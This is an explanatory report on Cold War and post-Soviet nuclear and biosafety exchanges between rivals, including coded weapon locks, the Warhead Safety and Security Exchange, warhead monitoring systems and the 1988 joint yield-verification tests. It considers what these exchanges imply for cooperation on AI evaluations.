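# Nuclear and biosafety exchanges that shared safety methods without revealing weapons secrets, and their limits as a model for AI evaluation

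## What nuclear and biological laboratories keep secret and what they can share

Since the early 1960s, rival states have at times helped each other prevent accidents and thefts involving nuclear weapons, nuclear material and dangerous pathogens. The United States did so with the Soviet Union, then Russia, and on a smaller scale with China. Laboratories in many countries also share methods for working safely with pathogens through the World Health Organization (WHO). In each case the partners wanted to share protective methods but withhold anything that would help the other side build a weapon or defeat one.

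They had a selfish reason to help, because a warhead stolen in Russia could go off in an American city and a virus that escapes from a laboratory can spread across borders. Siegfried Hecker, who became director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in 1986 and later led much of the American work with Russia, likes to repeat a Russian colleague's comparison. He told Phippen (2020), in *Doomed to Cooperate*, that both countries sit in the same nuclear boat, so a movement by one affects everyone aboard.

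The people who know how to prevent a weapon accident are largely the people who know how weapons work. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Russia had to bring home and dismantle an unprecedented number of warheads. Dismantling is the most dangerous part of a typical warhead's life, according to *U.S.-Russian teamwork kept nuclear weapons safe*, from CISAC, a security research center at Stanford University. Over the years the parts corrode and give off gases, and the explosives can become easier or harder to set off. An engineer must know a good deal about what is inside a warhead to tell which of these changes matter.

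An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Some evaluations look for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help with a biological attack. Researchers look to the nuclear and biological precedents because rival governments might want to cooperate on such tests, but tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities involve security information that could leak to the partner. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) discusses this risk.

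### Safety and security

Weapon safety means preventing a nuclear weapon from detonating by accident. For example, if an aircraft carrying a bomb crashes and burns, the bomb must not produce a nuclear explosion. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter in a US Department of Defense handbook, gives the limits that American designers have to meet. Before anyone sends the signals that enable the weapon, the chance of a nuclear detonation may not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million in an accident. A weapon is one-point safe if a detonation at a single point in its high explosive has at most a one in a million chance of producing a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT. Insensitive high explosive is so hard to set off by shock or heat that the chance of an accidental detonation is negligible.

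A foreign engineer can learn from these public figures what an American weapon has to withstand, but almost nothing about how its designers achieve that. The Department of Defense also separates safety from reliability, which is the probability that a weapon works as intended when the president orders its use. This distinction makes it easier to share safety information while keeping reliability information secret. But the two are harder to separate in an actual warhead, because designers trade safety features against performance.

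Weapon security means preventing the theft or unauthorized use of a weapon. The American two-person rule, for example, requires at least two vetted people who understand the task to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon. Coded locks inside the weapon, known as permissive action links, also guard against unauthorized use.

Material protection, control and accounting covers plutonium and highly enriched uranium, whether or not they are in a weapon. It combines guards, limits on access and measured records of how much material there is. A plant that weighs its plutonium and compares the result with its books can notice a theft. Hecker estimated that a bomb needs only about six kilograms of plutonium, and that Russia had close to 150,000 kilograms after the Soviet collapse.

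Biology has a similar pair of terms. Biosafety protects people and the environment from accidental exposure to biological agents, as when a technician handles a virus inside a ventilated cabinet to avoid breathing it in. Biosecurity prevents the theft or deliberate misuse of these agents and of knowledge about them, as when a laboratory locks its freezers and checks who holds the keys. Laboratories around the world treat WHO's *Laboratory biosafety manual, 4th edition* as a de facto standard for biosafety, and WHO's *Laboratory biosecurity guidance* (2024) covers biosecurity. The two aims can conflict, since a freezer label that lists the pathogens inside helps both firefighters and thieves.

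### Nuclear secrets in American law

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress replaced with a new version in 1954, created a category of secret information called Restricted Data. It covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, on the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, and on the use of those materials to produce energy. Most government secrets in the United States become secret because an official decides that they should be, but Restricted Data is "born classified". As Quist explains in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, it is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private person with no government contract thought of it.

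Senator Brien McMahon's draft of December 1945 would have left basic scientific information free and restricted only the related technical information. Legislators found the two too hard to separate, so the final Act controlled both. American law therefore treats this information as secret by default, and officials may release Restricted Data once they judge that publication carries no "undue risk to the common defense and security".

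Current practice is milder than the phrase "born classified" suggests. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI* (RD is Restricted Data), only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy may classify privately generated information, and only in writing. For any new information, the Department of Energy's classification director asks whether it would help another state or a terrorist group get a nuclear weapon, and whether it would help an enemy counter American ones. The director weighs this against the benefit to the public, and may not classify if significant doubt remains about the need. The director also starts from a list of presumptions, some of which fall into pairs:

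| Subject | Presumed secret | Presumed open |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon design | Detailed designs and functional descriptions | The fact that weapons use safety features such as insensitive high explosive |
| Materials | Properties under the conditions of a nuclear explosion, if useful mainly for weapon work | Properties of uranium and plutonium at ordinary temperature and pressure |
| Production | Details of the critical steps | General descriptions of the process |
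| Performance | Yields and deployments of specific weapons | Time, place and yield range of US nuclear tests |

The first row matters most for safety exchanges. An American engineer may tell a Russian one that a safety feature exists, but not how it fits into a particular warhead. Some safety information is also classified under a related category, Formerly Restricted Data. Despite its name, this category is still classified, and it includes some information on how the military stores weapons and keeps them safe.

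The U.S. Code's *Control of Information* further restricts sharing with foreigners, allowing American officials to give Restricted Data to another country only under specific exceptions. One exception covers health and safety but excludes anything about the design or fabrication of weapons. Another allows design information, but only for countries that contribute to mutual defense with the United States, so it does not apply to a rival. The simplest course was to keep the talks unclassified, as Rady Ilkaev, deputy scientific director of the Russian weapons institute at Sarov, proposed in December 1992.

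### Why biology has no equivalent

No American law makes biological knowledge secret as soon as it is discovered. The government can classify research it does or pays for and impose secrecy on some patent applications. A 1985 presidential directive leaves other fundamental research unrestricted.

One reason is historical. Physicists began withholding papers on nuclear fission in 1940, when the field was new. Petro argues in *Intelligence Support to the Life Science Community* that nuclear secrecy worked because so few people had the expertise, and the government could bring them into secure laboratories and fund them there. Tens of thousands of life scientists now work in an international network, and their fields are so interdependent that nobody could predict how a ban in one would affect the rest. Petro feared that broad restrictions would delay vaccines and other defenses against the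 attacks the restrictions were meant to prevent.

The other reason is the knowledge itself. A nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which a state can guard even where the physics is public. In biology, the National Academies' *Information Restriction and Control Regimes* found no "bright line" between defensive and offensive knowledge, since the basic science is essentially the same for a medicine and a weapon. The number of papers makes screening harder still. When the National Academies studied the question, the American Society for Microbiology alone published some 6,000 papers a year. The leading cryptography journal published about 20, and informal government review had worked fairly well in that field.

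Institutions can be as hard to sort as papers. According to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology, the Soviet Union ran much of its biological weapons program inside nearly 50 institutes and plants that passed as civilian, and outsiders learned its full size only when senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. A foreign partner that worked only with seemingly civilian institutes could still have been dealing with weapon makers.

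### Tacit knowledge

Classification rules deal with information that people can write down, which excludes much of what a weapon designer or a microbiologist knows. The chemist Michael Polanyi called this kind of knowledge tacit, because "we can know more than we can tell", and it passes mainly between people who work side by side.

*Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, by Dennis, collects evidence that nuclear weapons design depends partly on tacit knowledge, the know-how that documents don't convey. When the United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952, its designers had access to everything that Los Alamos had written down. Their first two tests still failed, and one explosion was too weak to destroy its test tower. Livermore was also trying out unfamiliar designs, so missing tacit knowledge may not fully explain the failures. The Soviet Union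 had documents from the spy Klaus Fuchs but likewise had to work out for itself many of the practices behind them. American laboratories need about ten years to train a very good astrophysicist as a weapon designer, and they had around 50 such designers at the height of the Cold War. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a weapons program down and makes it more expensive, but probably does not stop it.

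It is less clear whether biology has the same protection. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, whose work George Mason University (2024) summarizes, argues that even a thorough understanding of the civilian uses of biological agents does not easily turn into skill with weapons. The National Academies, however, judged that many laboratories could produce enough of a pathogen to cause deaths and panic. Tacit knowledge can also lose its value over time. Copying DNA by the polymerase chain reaction once depended on the one technician in each laboratory who had the skill, but laboratories now buy a machine to do it.

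Rivals who exchange written safety procedures therefore probably give away less than nervous officials fear, but they also learn less than they hope. To learn more, their engineers have to meet, and tacit knowledge spreads through meetings. At a workshop in Sarov in 2000, a Russian engineer remarked that nuclear weapons stink when taken apart, and the Americans nodded. The remark revealed no secret, but the nod meant something only because everyone in the room had experience that no document would have given them.

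### What a state may fear to reveal

"Weapons secrets" is a loose phrase, and it covers three different fears.

The most familiar risk of sharing is that a partner will learn how to build a weapon, or a better one. How much this matters depends on the partner. After visiting the Russian laboratories in 1992, Hecker and other Americans concluded that the Russian scientists were their equals, so Russia had comparatively little to learn about building weapons. China had carried out far fewer nuclear tests and had more to learn.

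A state may also fear that a partner will learn how to defeat its weapons, for instance what it would take to disable a warhead in flight. Sharing only with equally skilled partners does not remove this risk, because a rival that already builds excellent weapons is best placed to use such information.

States also keep their own weaknesses secret, such as which storage site has poor alarms or which guards have gone unpaid. At a planning meeting in Ekaterinburg in July 1993, a Russian official asked the American participant Paul White what to do when people can no longer be counted on to obey the rules. Asking this sensible safety question also meant admitting a problem with Russia's nuclear workforce. Human reliability later became one of the most important subjects of the talks.

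A method that reveals nothing about weapon design can still help an intruder. Knowing how a fence sensor works doesn't help anyone design a warhead, but a partner who learns which sensor protects which building has learned something about how to get in.

Hecker states in *Doomed to Cooperate*, a 2016 history of the work with Russia, that the work did not compromise either side's national security information, and the CISAC account contains the same claim. Both accounts come from participants in the exchanges, who were in a position to know what they had handed over. But a successful leak would leave few traces, so their word is good evidence rather than proof.

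### The laboratories and the exchanges

Three American laboratories do most of the country's nuclear weapons research. Los Alamos in New Mexico and Lawrence Livermore in California design the nuclear explosive, and Sandia, with sites in both states, engineers most of the other parts. Russia's two design institutes, often known by their Russian initials, are VNIIEF in Sarov and VNIITF in Snezhinsk, closed cities that were left off Soviet maps. A third Russian institute, VNIIA in Moscow, also joined the exchanges. The China Academy of Engineering Physics, based in Mianyang, Sichuan, designs China's nuclear weapons.

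The main exchanges are below, with the events that started or stopped them. Most of the dates for Russia come from CISAC, Phippen and Hecker.

- **Early 1960s:** American officials tell Soviet counterparts about the idea of coded locks on nuclear weapons.
- **1983:** WHO publishes the first edition of its biosafety manual.
- **1988:** American and Soviet weapon scientists measure nuclear explosions together at each other's test sites.
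- **November 1991:** Viktor Mikhailov, later Russia's minister of atomic energy, asks Washington for help with weapon safety and security.
- **December 1992:** Ilkaev proposes unclassified talks on weapon safety during a meeting at Los Alamos.
- **October 1993 to March 1994:** The two countries hold four symposia on weapon safety and security, two in each country.
- **1994:** The US Department of Energy lets its laboratories start work with Russian ones on protecting nuclear material.
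- **December 1994:** The two governments sign the Weapons Safety and Security Exchange agreement, which takes effect in June 1995.
- **Mid-1990s:** American laboratories and the China Academy of Engineering Physics begin an exchange on arms control and the protection of nuclear material.
- **March 1996:** President Bill Clinton authorizes collaboration between the three American and three Russian weapons laboratories.
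- **1996 to 2002:** The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency develop ways to check weapon material behind an information barrier, which releases only an agreed result.
- **1999:** A committee of the US Congress accuses China of stealing weapon secrets, and the laboratory exchange with China ends.
- **2000:** Washington and Moscow renew the Weapons Safety and Security Exchange agreement for five years.
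- **2005:** They let it lapse.
- **February 2014:** The Ukraine crisis begins, and both governments stop authorizing meetings between their weapon scientists.
- **March 2016:** The United States and China open a joint center for nuclear security training in Beijing.
- **2024:** WHO publishes its laboratory biosecurity guidance.

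## Sharing weapon locks and warhead security between rivals

An engineer can help make another country's nuclear weapons safer by describing an idea and leaving that country to build it, by judging whether the country's own plan will work, or by building something jointly with its engineers. American experts have done all three, with the Soviet Union, France and Russia. The approaches need very different amounts of contact, and one that works for a simple lock may not work for a device deep inside a warhead.

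### Permissive action links and the Soviet Union

The United States first wanted coded locks, or permissive action links (PALs), to keep its own allies from using American nuclear weapons without permission. In December 1960, members of Congress touring NATO bases found American nuclear bombs on allied aircraft, with little more than one American sentry to stop a pilot from taking off with a bomb. In June 1962, President John F. Kennedy ordered PALs for American weapons in NATO.

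Early weapon locks were electromechanical. A switch in the arming circuit closed only with a secret code, which was kept away from the weapon. A competent weapons engineer could design a lock from that description, which reveals nothing about the shape of the plutonium, the explosive around it or the size of the blast. The engineer would need to design a new lock anyway, because the American one would not fit a Soviet weapon.

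The idea of permissive action links (PALs), coded locks on nuclear weapons, reached the Soviet Union through open and informal channels. An American magazine article mentioned it in 1961. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, spoke publicly about PALs at an arms control symposium in Ann Arbor, Michigan. In 1963 Americans raised the subject with Soviet counterparts at Pugwash, the unofficial conferences for scientists from both blocs, and in Chicago. *Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) treats these contacts as a deliberate transfer of security technology to an enemy.

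The disclosure carried some risk. A Soviet planner who knew that American weapons in Europe needed a code from higher up also knew that cutting communications might leave them locked. American officials evidently thought this risk was small enough to accept. It is harder to show that the disclosure helped. The Soviet Union later put locks on its own weapons, but it had always wanted tight central control over them and might have added the locks without any American hint.

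Later PALs are much harder to explain in general terms. Codes grew from a few digits to as many as twelve, and locks began to shut down after too many wrong tries. Designers also moved them deep into the weapon, so a thief could not simply cut out the lock and join the wires. To show why nobody can bypass such a lock, an engineer has to say which signals the warhead needs, where they run and what happens when someone interferes with them, which is close to explaining how the warhead works.

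Some safety devices have the same problem. An environmental sensing device distinguishes a weapon's normal flight from an abnormal event, such as a fall from a loading truck. That function isn't secret, but the settings of a real device depend on how hard its missile accelerates and for how long, and this information would be valuable to a rival.

### Negative guidance and France

France tested its first nuclear weapon in 1960 and built its arsenal without the kind of American help that Britain received. By the early 1970s some American officials wanted to help France, at least with safety. John Morse, who had handled NATO affairs at the Pentagon, wrote in 1971 that he found it hard to understand why the United States had not pressed the matter before.

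American law kept officials from simply handing Restricted Data to France, so the two sides settled on a practice known as negative guidance. French scientists described their plans, and the Americans indicated whether the French were on the right track but supplied no designs of their own. If a plan was a dead end, the French dropped it and came back with another.

Yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot. Each carries at most one bit of information, but a well-chosen question can halve the number of remaining options, so ten questions are enough to pick one design out of 1,024. A single answer can also save a country a failed underground test, and with it a great deal of money and perhaps a year of work.

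Negative guidance can therefore help with weapon design as easily as with safety, and in France it apparently helped with both. The political scientist Richard Ullman, who made the arrangement public in 1989, reported that the Americans also helped the French make their warheads smaller. The method keeps the adviser's own designs secret, but it doesn't limit what the partner learns to do with the advice unless someone also limits the questions.

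A partner that asks for advice has to reveal its own work. France could accept doing so with an ally, but a Soviet designer could hardly have described a warhead to Americans and waited for their approval. Rivals have therefore used this method only where they could avoid revealing details of the weapon itself. In 2000, for example, Russian and American engineers compared their procedures for dismantling warheads, and the Americans left confident that the Russian procedures were as rigorous as their own.

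### The Warhead Safety and Security Exchange

That comparison took place under the 1994 Warhead Safety and Security Exchange agreement (WSSX). Much of what outsiders know about how it worked comes from its participants. *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement* (Hecker, 2023) contains their recollections, which Hecker collected between 2012 and 2015.

The engineers began with containers for pits, the plutonium cores of warheads. Sandia was designing an accident-resistant one under the Nunn-Lugar program, which paid for much of the American help to the former Soviet arsenal. International standards specified the impacts and fires it had to survive. But the container also had to fit the pit and carry away its heat, so the designers needed to know the size and heat output of a Russian pit, which are sensitive facts. Jerry Freedman of Sandia remembered these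 as delicate issues that the two sides had to settle at the start.

In 1993, while the governments were still considering a formal agreement, Sandia used its own money to start smaller projects. By the end of September it had 40 projects worth a total of $500,000, and the Americans had met several hundred Russian specialists. Rodion Voznyuk of the Russian institute at Snezhinsk thought these early workshops mattered because they showed Russian security officers that scientists could talk without breaking the rules. At about the same time, Americans invited Arkady Brish, a veteran Russian designer, to lecture in the United States. His minister told him he could explain broad approaches but not details.

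WSSX then divided the work among three groups, each with an American and a Russian chair:

- **Dismantlement:** Los Alamos and VNIIEF dealt with safety and security while warheads are taken apart.
- **External protection:** Sandia and VNIIA dealt with storage, transport and other measures outside the warhead.
- **Emergencies:** Livermore and VNIITF dealt with accident response and the handling of sensitive information.

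Progress was easier on subjects further from the inside of the warhead. German Smirnov, the Russian chair of the external protection group, said his group could move forward more easily because its subjects were the least sensitive. That group delivered rail cars, tools and emergency equipment. The dismantlement group held only one workshop on dismantlement safety, in June 2000, although the Russians had first raised the subject in December 1992.

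The most famous moment of the exchange came at that workshop. Explosives in old warheads can stick to the parts around them, and prying them off is dangerous. Livermore specialists explained that they dissolved the explosive with dimethyl sulfoxide, a common industrial solvent. According to CISAC, a Russian participant stood up and declared that the Americans had just given them a gift. The method is almost ideal to share because it solves a serious safety problem but reveals little about how to build a better bomb.

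Russian officials believed that the United States had promised them high-speed computers for keeping their stockpile safe without nuclear tests, but the State and Commerce Departments refused to allow the transfer. A computer that can simulate how an old warhead ages can also help simulate a new one, and nobody found a way to allow the first use without the second. Freedman said the refusal remained a sore point for years.

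According to Olga Vorontsova of VNIIEF, the participants recognized three classes of information: what they could not exchange under any condition, what only American and Russian specialists could exchange, and what they could share with the whole world. WSSX worked mostly with the second class, and Vorontsova regarded the procedures for exchanging it as one of the program's achievements. A Russian participant quoted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2023) said both sides soon understood the boundaries, and could not remember either side trying to abuse the other's trust.

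Using models also let visitors judge a technique without seeing a real warhead. At Snezhinsk, engineers used a model assembly to show how to find and remove explosive parts. The assembly appears in photographs in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *WSSX* gallery.

### TOBOS and the monitoring of warhead containers

The most ambitious joint project concerned warheads in storage and in transit. Russia wanted to know at any moment whether each one was where it should be and whether anyone had tampered with it. Russian institutes and companies designed the Automated Monitoring and Inventory System (AMIS), which monitors a warhead's condition inside its container. Sandia meanwhile developed a comparable American system, Platform T-1.

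VNIIA and Sandia began planning experiments in 1998, and in December 1999 VNIIA opened a test site in the south of Moscow. Mann, Sviridov and Zimovets, in *Weapon Storage Technology Demonstration Facility*, describe it as an unclassified version of what happens at a Russian military storage site. A test went as follows:

1. A truck arrives with a weapon or other dangerous cargo, and a crane lifts off the container.
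2. Staff move the container to a reception room, inspect it and verify the cargo.
3. They attach a monitoring device to the container and enter it in the inventory.
4. They take the container into a vault under strict access rules and dock it at an assigned place.
5. The device reports at regular intervals to an alarm station on the site and to VNIIA's main laboratory, 15 kilometers away.

Both sides could discuss every step in this sequence because none requires anyone to say what is inside the container. The device detects when someone moves or opens the container, regardless of whether it holds a modern warhead, an old one or a block of concrete. The Americans also did not need to know where the real storage sites were or how many warheads each one held.

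Sandia then sent VNIIA a T-1 and received an AMIS in return. Each laboratory tested the other's system and found that it worked and did much the same job as its own. The exchange let each side confirm the other's work while both took a comparable risk.

The next stage was TOBOS, a Russian abbreviation for technologies that keep dangerous systems safe. It was meant to move the monitoring technique from the laboratory to its intended users, the 12th Main Directorate of Russia's Ministry of Defense, which guards the country's warheads. The directorate offered a military research center in the north of Saint Petersburg, where the teams tested versions for storage buildings, trucks and trains. Andrey Sviridov of VNIIA believed TOBOS was the only WSSX project to involve military specialists as well as weapon laboratories from both countries. When it ended, work began on installing some of the technology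 in the ministry's own facilities.

Buying the T-1 would have been a security risk for Russia, because a device that is attached to every warhead container and sends regular reports is what a foreign spy would want to install. Russian officers could not be expected to accept an American assurance that it reported only to them. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, considered cooperative development essential if Russian technical and security experts were to accept technology that the United States proposed. With a system of their own, the Russians could check every part and change it later without telling anyone.

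Sviridov calls AMIS a Russian system, while Greg Mann of Sandia says the two laboratories established it jointly. Both descriptions may be fair, since the Americans contributed support, a comparable system and years of testing, and Russia ended up with equipment it could regard as Russian.

### American software for Russia's warhead inventory

A separate American program went further and supplied the equipment. A Stimson Center account by an American who worked on the program describes how Russia tracked its warheads in the early 1990s. A paper "passport" traveled with each warhead and recorded everything anyone did to it. Storage sites faxed their data to Moscow. The 12th Main Directorate estimated a full count would take two to three weeks.

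In 1995 American experts demonstrated in Moscow how a commercial Oracle database could track warheads from place to place. They filled it with invented records based on unclassified historical data about Russian sites. The Russians were interested but feared that the software might contain a backdoor that would let the West track their arsenal.

After weeks of negotiation, Oracle agreed to let Russian software experts read its code at its headquarters in California. They worked in a clean room and could not bring any electronics, or even a pen and paper. The United States also provided shielding for the server rooms, so that nobody outside could pick up their signals. American export law prevented the United States from sharing the classified standard for such rooms, so the Russians got the best material on the commercial market. The Ministry of Defense then X-rayed the hardware and reviewed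 the software before putting the system into use.

The finished system cost the United States about $115 million, reached 42 sites and could count the entire inventory in a couple of hours. Experts from the two countries spent years discussing how such systems should work, and the American and Russian systems ended up quite similar. But the experts did not need to exchange serial numbers, passcodes, current operational data or schedules for building and dismantling warheads. The Americans could not enter the command center in Moscow once it was complete, even though they had paid for it.

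The Russians could therefore use a complicated American product without trusting the Americans very much, as long as they could inspect it and it worked without the Americans knowing what it contained.

### Why the exchange ended

As far as the participants' accounts show, neither WSSX nor TOBOS ended because of a leaked secret. The subject of the exchange had changed in 2000, when the two governments renewed the agreement and added warhead dismantlement in what Paul White of Los Alamos called a deliberately ambiguous statement. Laboratories then started to work on transparency, meaning ways to prove to the other country that a warhead had been taken apart.

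Voznyuk said it was difficult to keep transparency work at a conceptual level, without getting into details. His institute proposed computer modeling of dismantlement, but the authorities rejected it. By 2003 politicians were telling the Russian side not to sign new contracts. Washington later asked for additional documents on liability and intellectual property, and the dispute over them caused further delay. The agreement lapsed in 2005, but existing work continued. Sandia and VNIIA were still preparing a workshop on common security principles for 2007, and the Americans finished the last projects by 2009.

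Several Americans also blamed themselves. Richard Smith of Sandia recalled that a large increase in funding around 2000 brought arms control, nonproliferation and many more laboratories into the program. The program had been easier to defend when it was narrow and modestly funded, because officials on both sides could say exactly what it was for.

### Ding's explanation

It is easy to see why a country would want its enemies to have safe weapons. Why, then, did the United States help the Soviet Union and Russia but refuse China and Pakistan? Most scholars have looked for the answer in motives, such as the political cost of helping or the fear of spreading weapons. Ding argues that the technology itself also matters, because some devices are hard to share even when both governments want to. His argument has three premises:

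1. To make a complex safety device work, engineers need tacit knowledge, which they can pass on only by working together.
2. Complex devices are tied into the rest of the weapon, so engineers who discuss them in depth may reveal how it works.
3. Engineers can pass on the know-how without the secrets only if they already trust each other and know where the limits are, and this takes sustained technical cooperation.

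It follows that states can share a simple device with almost anyone but will share a complex one only after their experts have built up a working relationship. Ding tests this on four cases, using interviews and archives:

| Recipient and period | Technology | Technical cooperation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–63 | Basic | Weak | Shared |
| China, 1990–99 | Complex | Too weak | Withheld |
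| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Complex | Weak | Withheld |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Complex | Strong | Shared |

China asked the United States for help with PALs and did not get it. The decision not to share them with Pakistan is more surprising, because by 2001 Pakistan was an American partner against al-Qaeda and the United States badly wanted Pakistan's weapons to be secure. An American aid package of about $100 million included training and equipment for guarding nuclear sites, but not PALs. American officials worried about the law and about what sharing PALs might reveal. Pakistani officers feared that an American lock would contain a hidden off switch that the United States could use to disable their weapons in a war with India.

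Both fears fit Ding's account. Pakistan could have dismissed its suspicion only by examining the lock in detail, which the Americans did not want to allow. Russian experts resolved a similar deadlock by reading Oracle's code, but Oracle's database was a commercial product, so the company could show them the code without endangering American weapons.

### How well the explanation holds up

With only four cases, other explanations also fit. Only the two successes involved Moscow. The United States may simply help states whose arsenals are already as advanced as its own, because they have little to learn about building bombs. That rule predicts all four results without relying on tacit knowledge or trust. Unlike Ding's argument, however, it does not explain why the Americans thought a public speech was enough in 1962 but spent a decade on workshops and joint tests in the 1990s.

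The collapse of the Soviet Union is another rival explanation for the Russian case. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapons in Russia* (2004) puts the Soviet stockpile in late 1991 at more than 27,000 nuclear weapons, spread over several republics that were about to become separate countries. Other unclassified estimates for 1990 are as high as about 40,000. Washington and Moscow both had urgent reasons to agree on American help. Money was also a motive. Yuri Barmakov, who directed VNIIA, admitted that his institute's first motives were curiosity and "materialistic interest".

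The crisis surely explains much of the timing, but it can't fully explain the cooperation. Barmakov's institute became more interested in the scientific problems as its finances improved. The experts had also met before the collapse, most importantly at the joint nuclear tests of 1988, which Evgeny Avrorin of VNIITF considered decisive for everything that followed. China and Pakistan had no comparable experience with American weapon scientists. Most plausibly, the crisis made both governments willing to cooperate, and they already had experts who knew how to do so from earlier contact.

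Legal barriers only partly explain these outcomes. The Atomic Energy Act restricted sharing design information with both Russia and China, yet the results differed. The law matters more in Pakistan's case, because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bars the United States from helping any state outside the five recognized nuclear powers to make or acquire nuclear weapons. It is debatable whether a lock counts as such help, but the treaty gave American officials a good reason for caution regardless of the lock's complexity.

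The most serious difficulty is that "complex" can mean two different things: that a device has many parts and is hard to operate, or that an engineer cannot explain it without explaining the warhead. AMIS was complex in the first sense, since it needed sensors, software, procedures and years of tests, but it stayed outside the warhead, whereas a modern PAL is inside. Russia therefore received help with a complicated external system, while China and Pakistan failed to get help with an internal one. The results could differ because of where the device is located rather than how strong the relationship was.

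WSSX does not appear to include a case in which two rivals with strong technical ties shared the workings of a modern PAL, which would be a decisive test. Its record suggests that trust helped engineers work close to the limits of what they could share, but they still had to stop when the work became too specific. The evidence better supports Ding's claim that complicated equipment requires sustained contact. For example, the parties could inspect the code for the Russian inventory system in weeks, but they needed years to agree on what the system should do.

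It is also hard to tell whether trust comes before sharing or grows out of it. The Russian military accepted armored blankets for warheads first, then fences, and only later a computerized inventory. Each success made the next step easier. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) similarly concludes from PALs that contact between experts can be critical for later cooperation. If so, rivals who lack trust have reason to begin with something small and need not refuse all help.

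### Objections to helping a rival

Some critics worry that a state with safer weapons will take more risks with them. A government that trusts its locks may send weapons out to more bases or keep them on higher alert. This worry has some basis, because locks called permissive action links (PALs) made it easier for the United States to leave nuclear bombs on allied aircraft in Europe. That practice had alarmed Congress when only a sentry protected the bombs.

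How much the objection matters depends on the kind of help. A better solvent for old explosives gives a country no reason to put missiles on alert. The inventory system might have given Russia a reason, because it could in principle have helped Russia manage warheads that were ready for use. Before paying for equipment at missile bases, the Pentagon therefore required extensive analysis and Russian assurances that the system would cover only warheads in storage. The assurances were hard to verify, but a donor can at least try to limit this risk by setting conditions on its help.

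Others object that such help rewards states for building nuclear weapons, and may lead the next state that wants them to expect that the world will accept its weapons too. This objection is weak in Russia's case, because its arsenal was decades old and the Non-Proliferation Treaty already recognized it as a nuclear power. It is stronger for Pakistan, which tested its weapons in 1998 in defiance of American pressure. Even there, a government seems unlikely to pay the enormous cost of a nuclear program and accept sanctions in the hope of getting help with securing its weapons.

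Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, thought the danger of unauthorized use outweighed such concerns. "Anybody who joins the club should be helped to get this," he said of PALs, and he named India, Pakistan, China and Iran as possible cases. Sandia National Laboratories more cautiously proposed that the United States discuss the principles of safety and security with other nuclear states while protecting its own secrets. Principles can be shared without opening a warhead, as the idea of the PAL was in the early 1960s.

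Refusing to share also has a drawback. Pakistan later developed coded controls by itself, and because the United States had not taken part, it had little way of knowing how well they worked.

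## Measuring a weapon or a test without revealing its design

A state can help a rival secure its warheads without learning anything about them. Arms control, however, requires one side to learn something about the other's weapons, such as the size of a test explosion or whether the object in a container is really a warhead. The instruments that can determine this usually collect much more information than is needed.

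An information barrier is a combination of equipment and procedures that measures a secret object and releases only an agreed result, such as yes or no, so the inspector never sees the secret measurements. Redaction, in which somebody reads the full record and blacks out the secret parts, leaves a full record that a spy can steal. The recipient also has to trust that the censor hid only secrets and not evidence of cheating. A government could instead let a trusted foreign inspector see everything and promise to keep quiet, but it could not make the inspector forget what they saw.

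### The Joint Verification Experiment

American and Soviet weapon scientists began in 1988 with an instrument that detects little besides the size of an explosion, a simpler approach than a barrier. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974), better known as the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, forbids underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons. It did not enter into force until 1990, mainly because the two countries could not agree on how to verify compliance.

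American officials estimated Soviet yields from seismic waves recorded outside the Soviet Union. *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods* (Lamb, 1988) reports that the State Department put the uncertainty at a factor of two, so a 150-kiloton test could look like anything from 75 to 300 kilotons. The Reagan administration wanted to measure the shock wave at the test site instead. According to *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* in the Los Angeles Times, Soviet officials agreed in 1987 to reconsider their opposition to on-site checks, as long as the method did not reveal how the bombs were built.

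The two governments then agreed to explode one device at each country's test site while the other country's scientists took measurements. The American test, code-named Kearsarge, took place in Nevada on August 17, 1988, and the Soviet test followed at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan on September 14. At both explosions, each side could use distant seismometers as well as cables a few meters from the device. Each side also gave the other the yields and geological data for five of its earlier tests, which helped both correct their seismic estimates.

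Moscow had first suggested that each country bring its own device to the other's site. The visitors would have known the yield from the design and could have checked both methods against it. But they would have had to take a nuclear device into a rival's territory without revealing its design. In the end, each country exploded its own device at home.

The cable method works because, in a given rock, a larger explosion drives its shock wave outward faster:

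1. A crew drills a second hole beside the one that holds the device. For a test near 150 kilotons it goes down about 650 meters and ends within about 10 meters of the device.
2. The crew lowers an electrical cable into this hole and connects it to a recorder on the surface.
3. The recorder sends a pulse down the cable every 10 to 90 microseconds.
4. The shock wave crushes the cable, starting near the device and moving up. Each pulse bounces back from the crushed point, and its round-trip time gives the length of cable that is left.
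5. From that length and the distance between the holes, the team calculates how far the shock wave has traveled.

For the kinds of rock at the Nevada site, American scientists then used an empirical formula:

R = 6.29 × W^(1/3) × (t / W^(1/3))^0.475

Here R is the distance of the shock wave from the device in meters, t is the time since the explosion in milliseconds, and W is the yield in kilotons. After two milliseconds, the shock wave is about 21.0 meters away for a 150-kiloton explosion, the largest legal test, and about 22.1 meters away for a 200-kiloton explosion, which exceeds the limit by a third. Because the difference is only about one meter, surveyors had to map the holes with lasers or gyroscopes.

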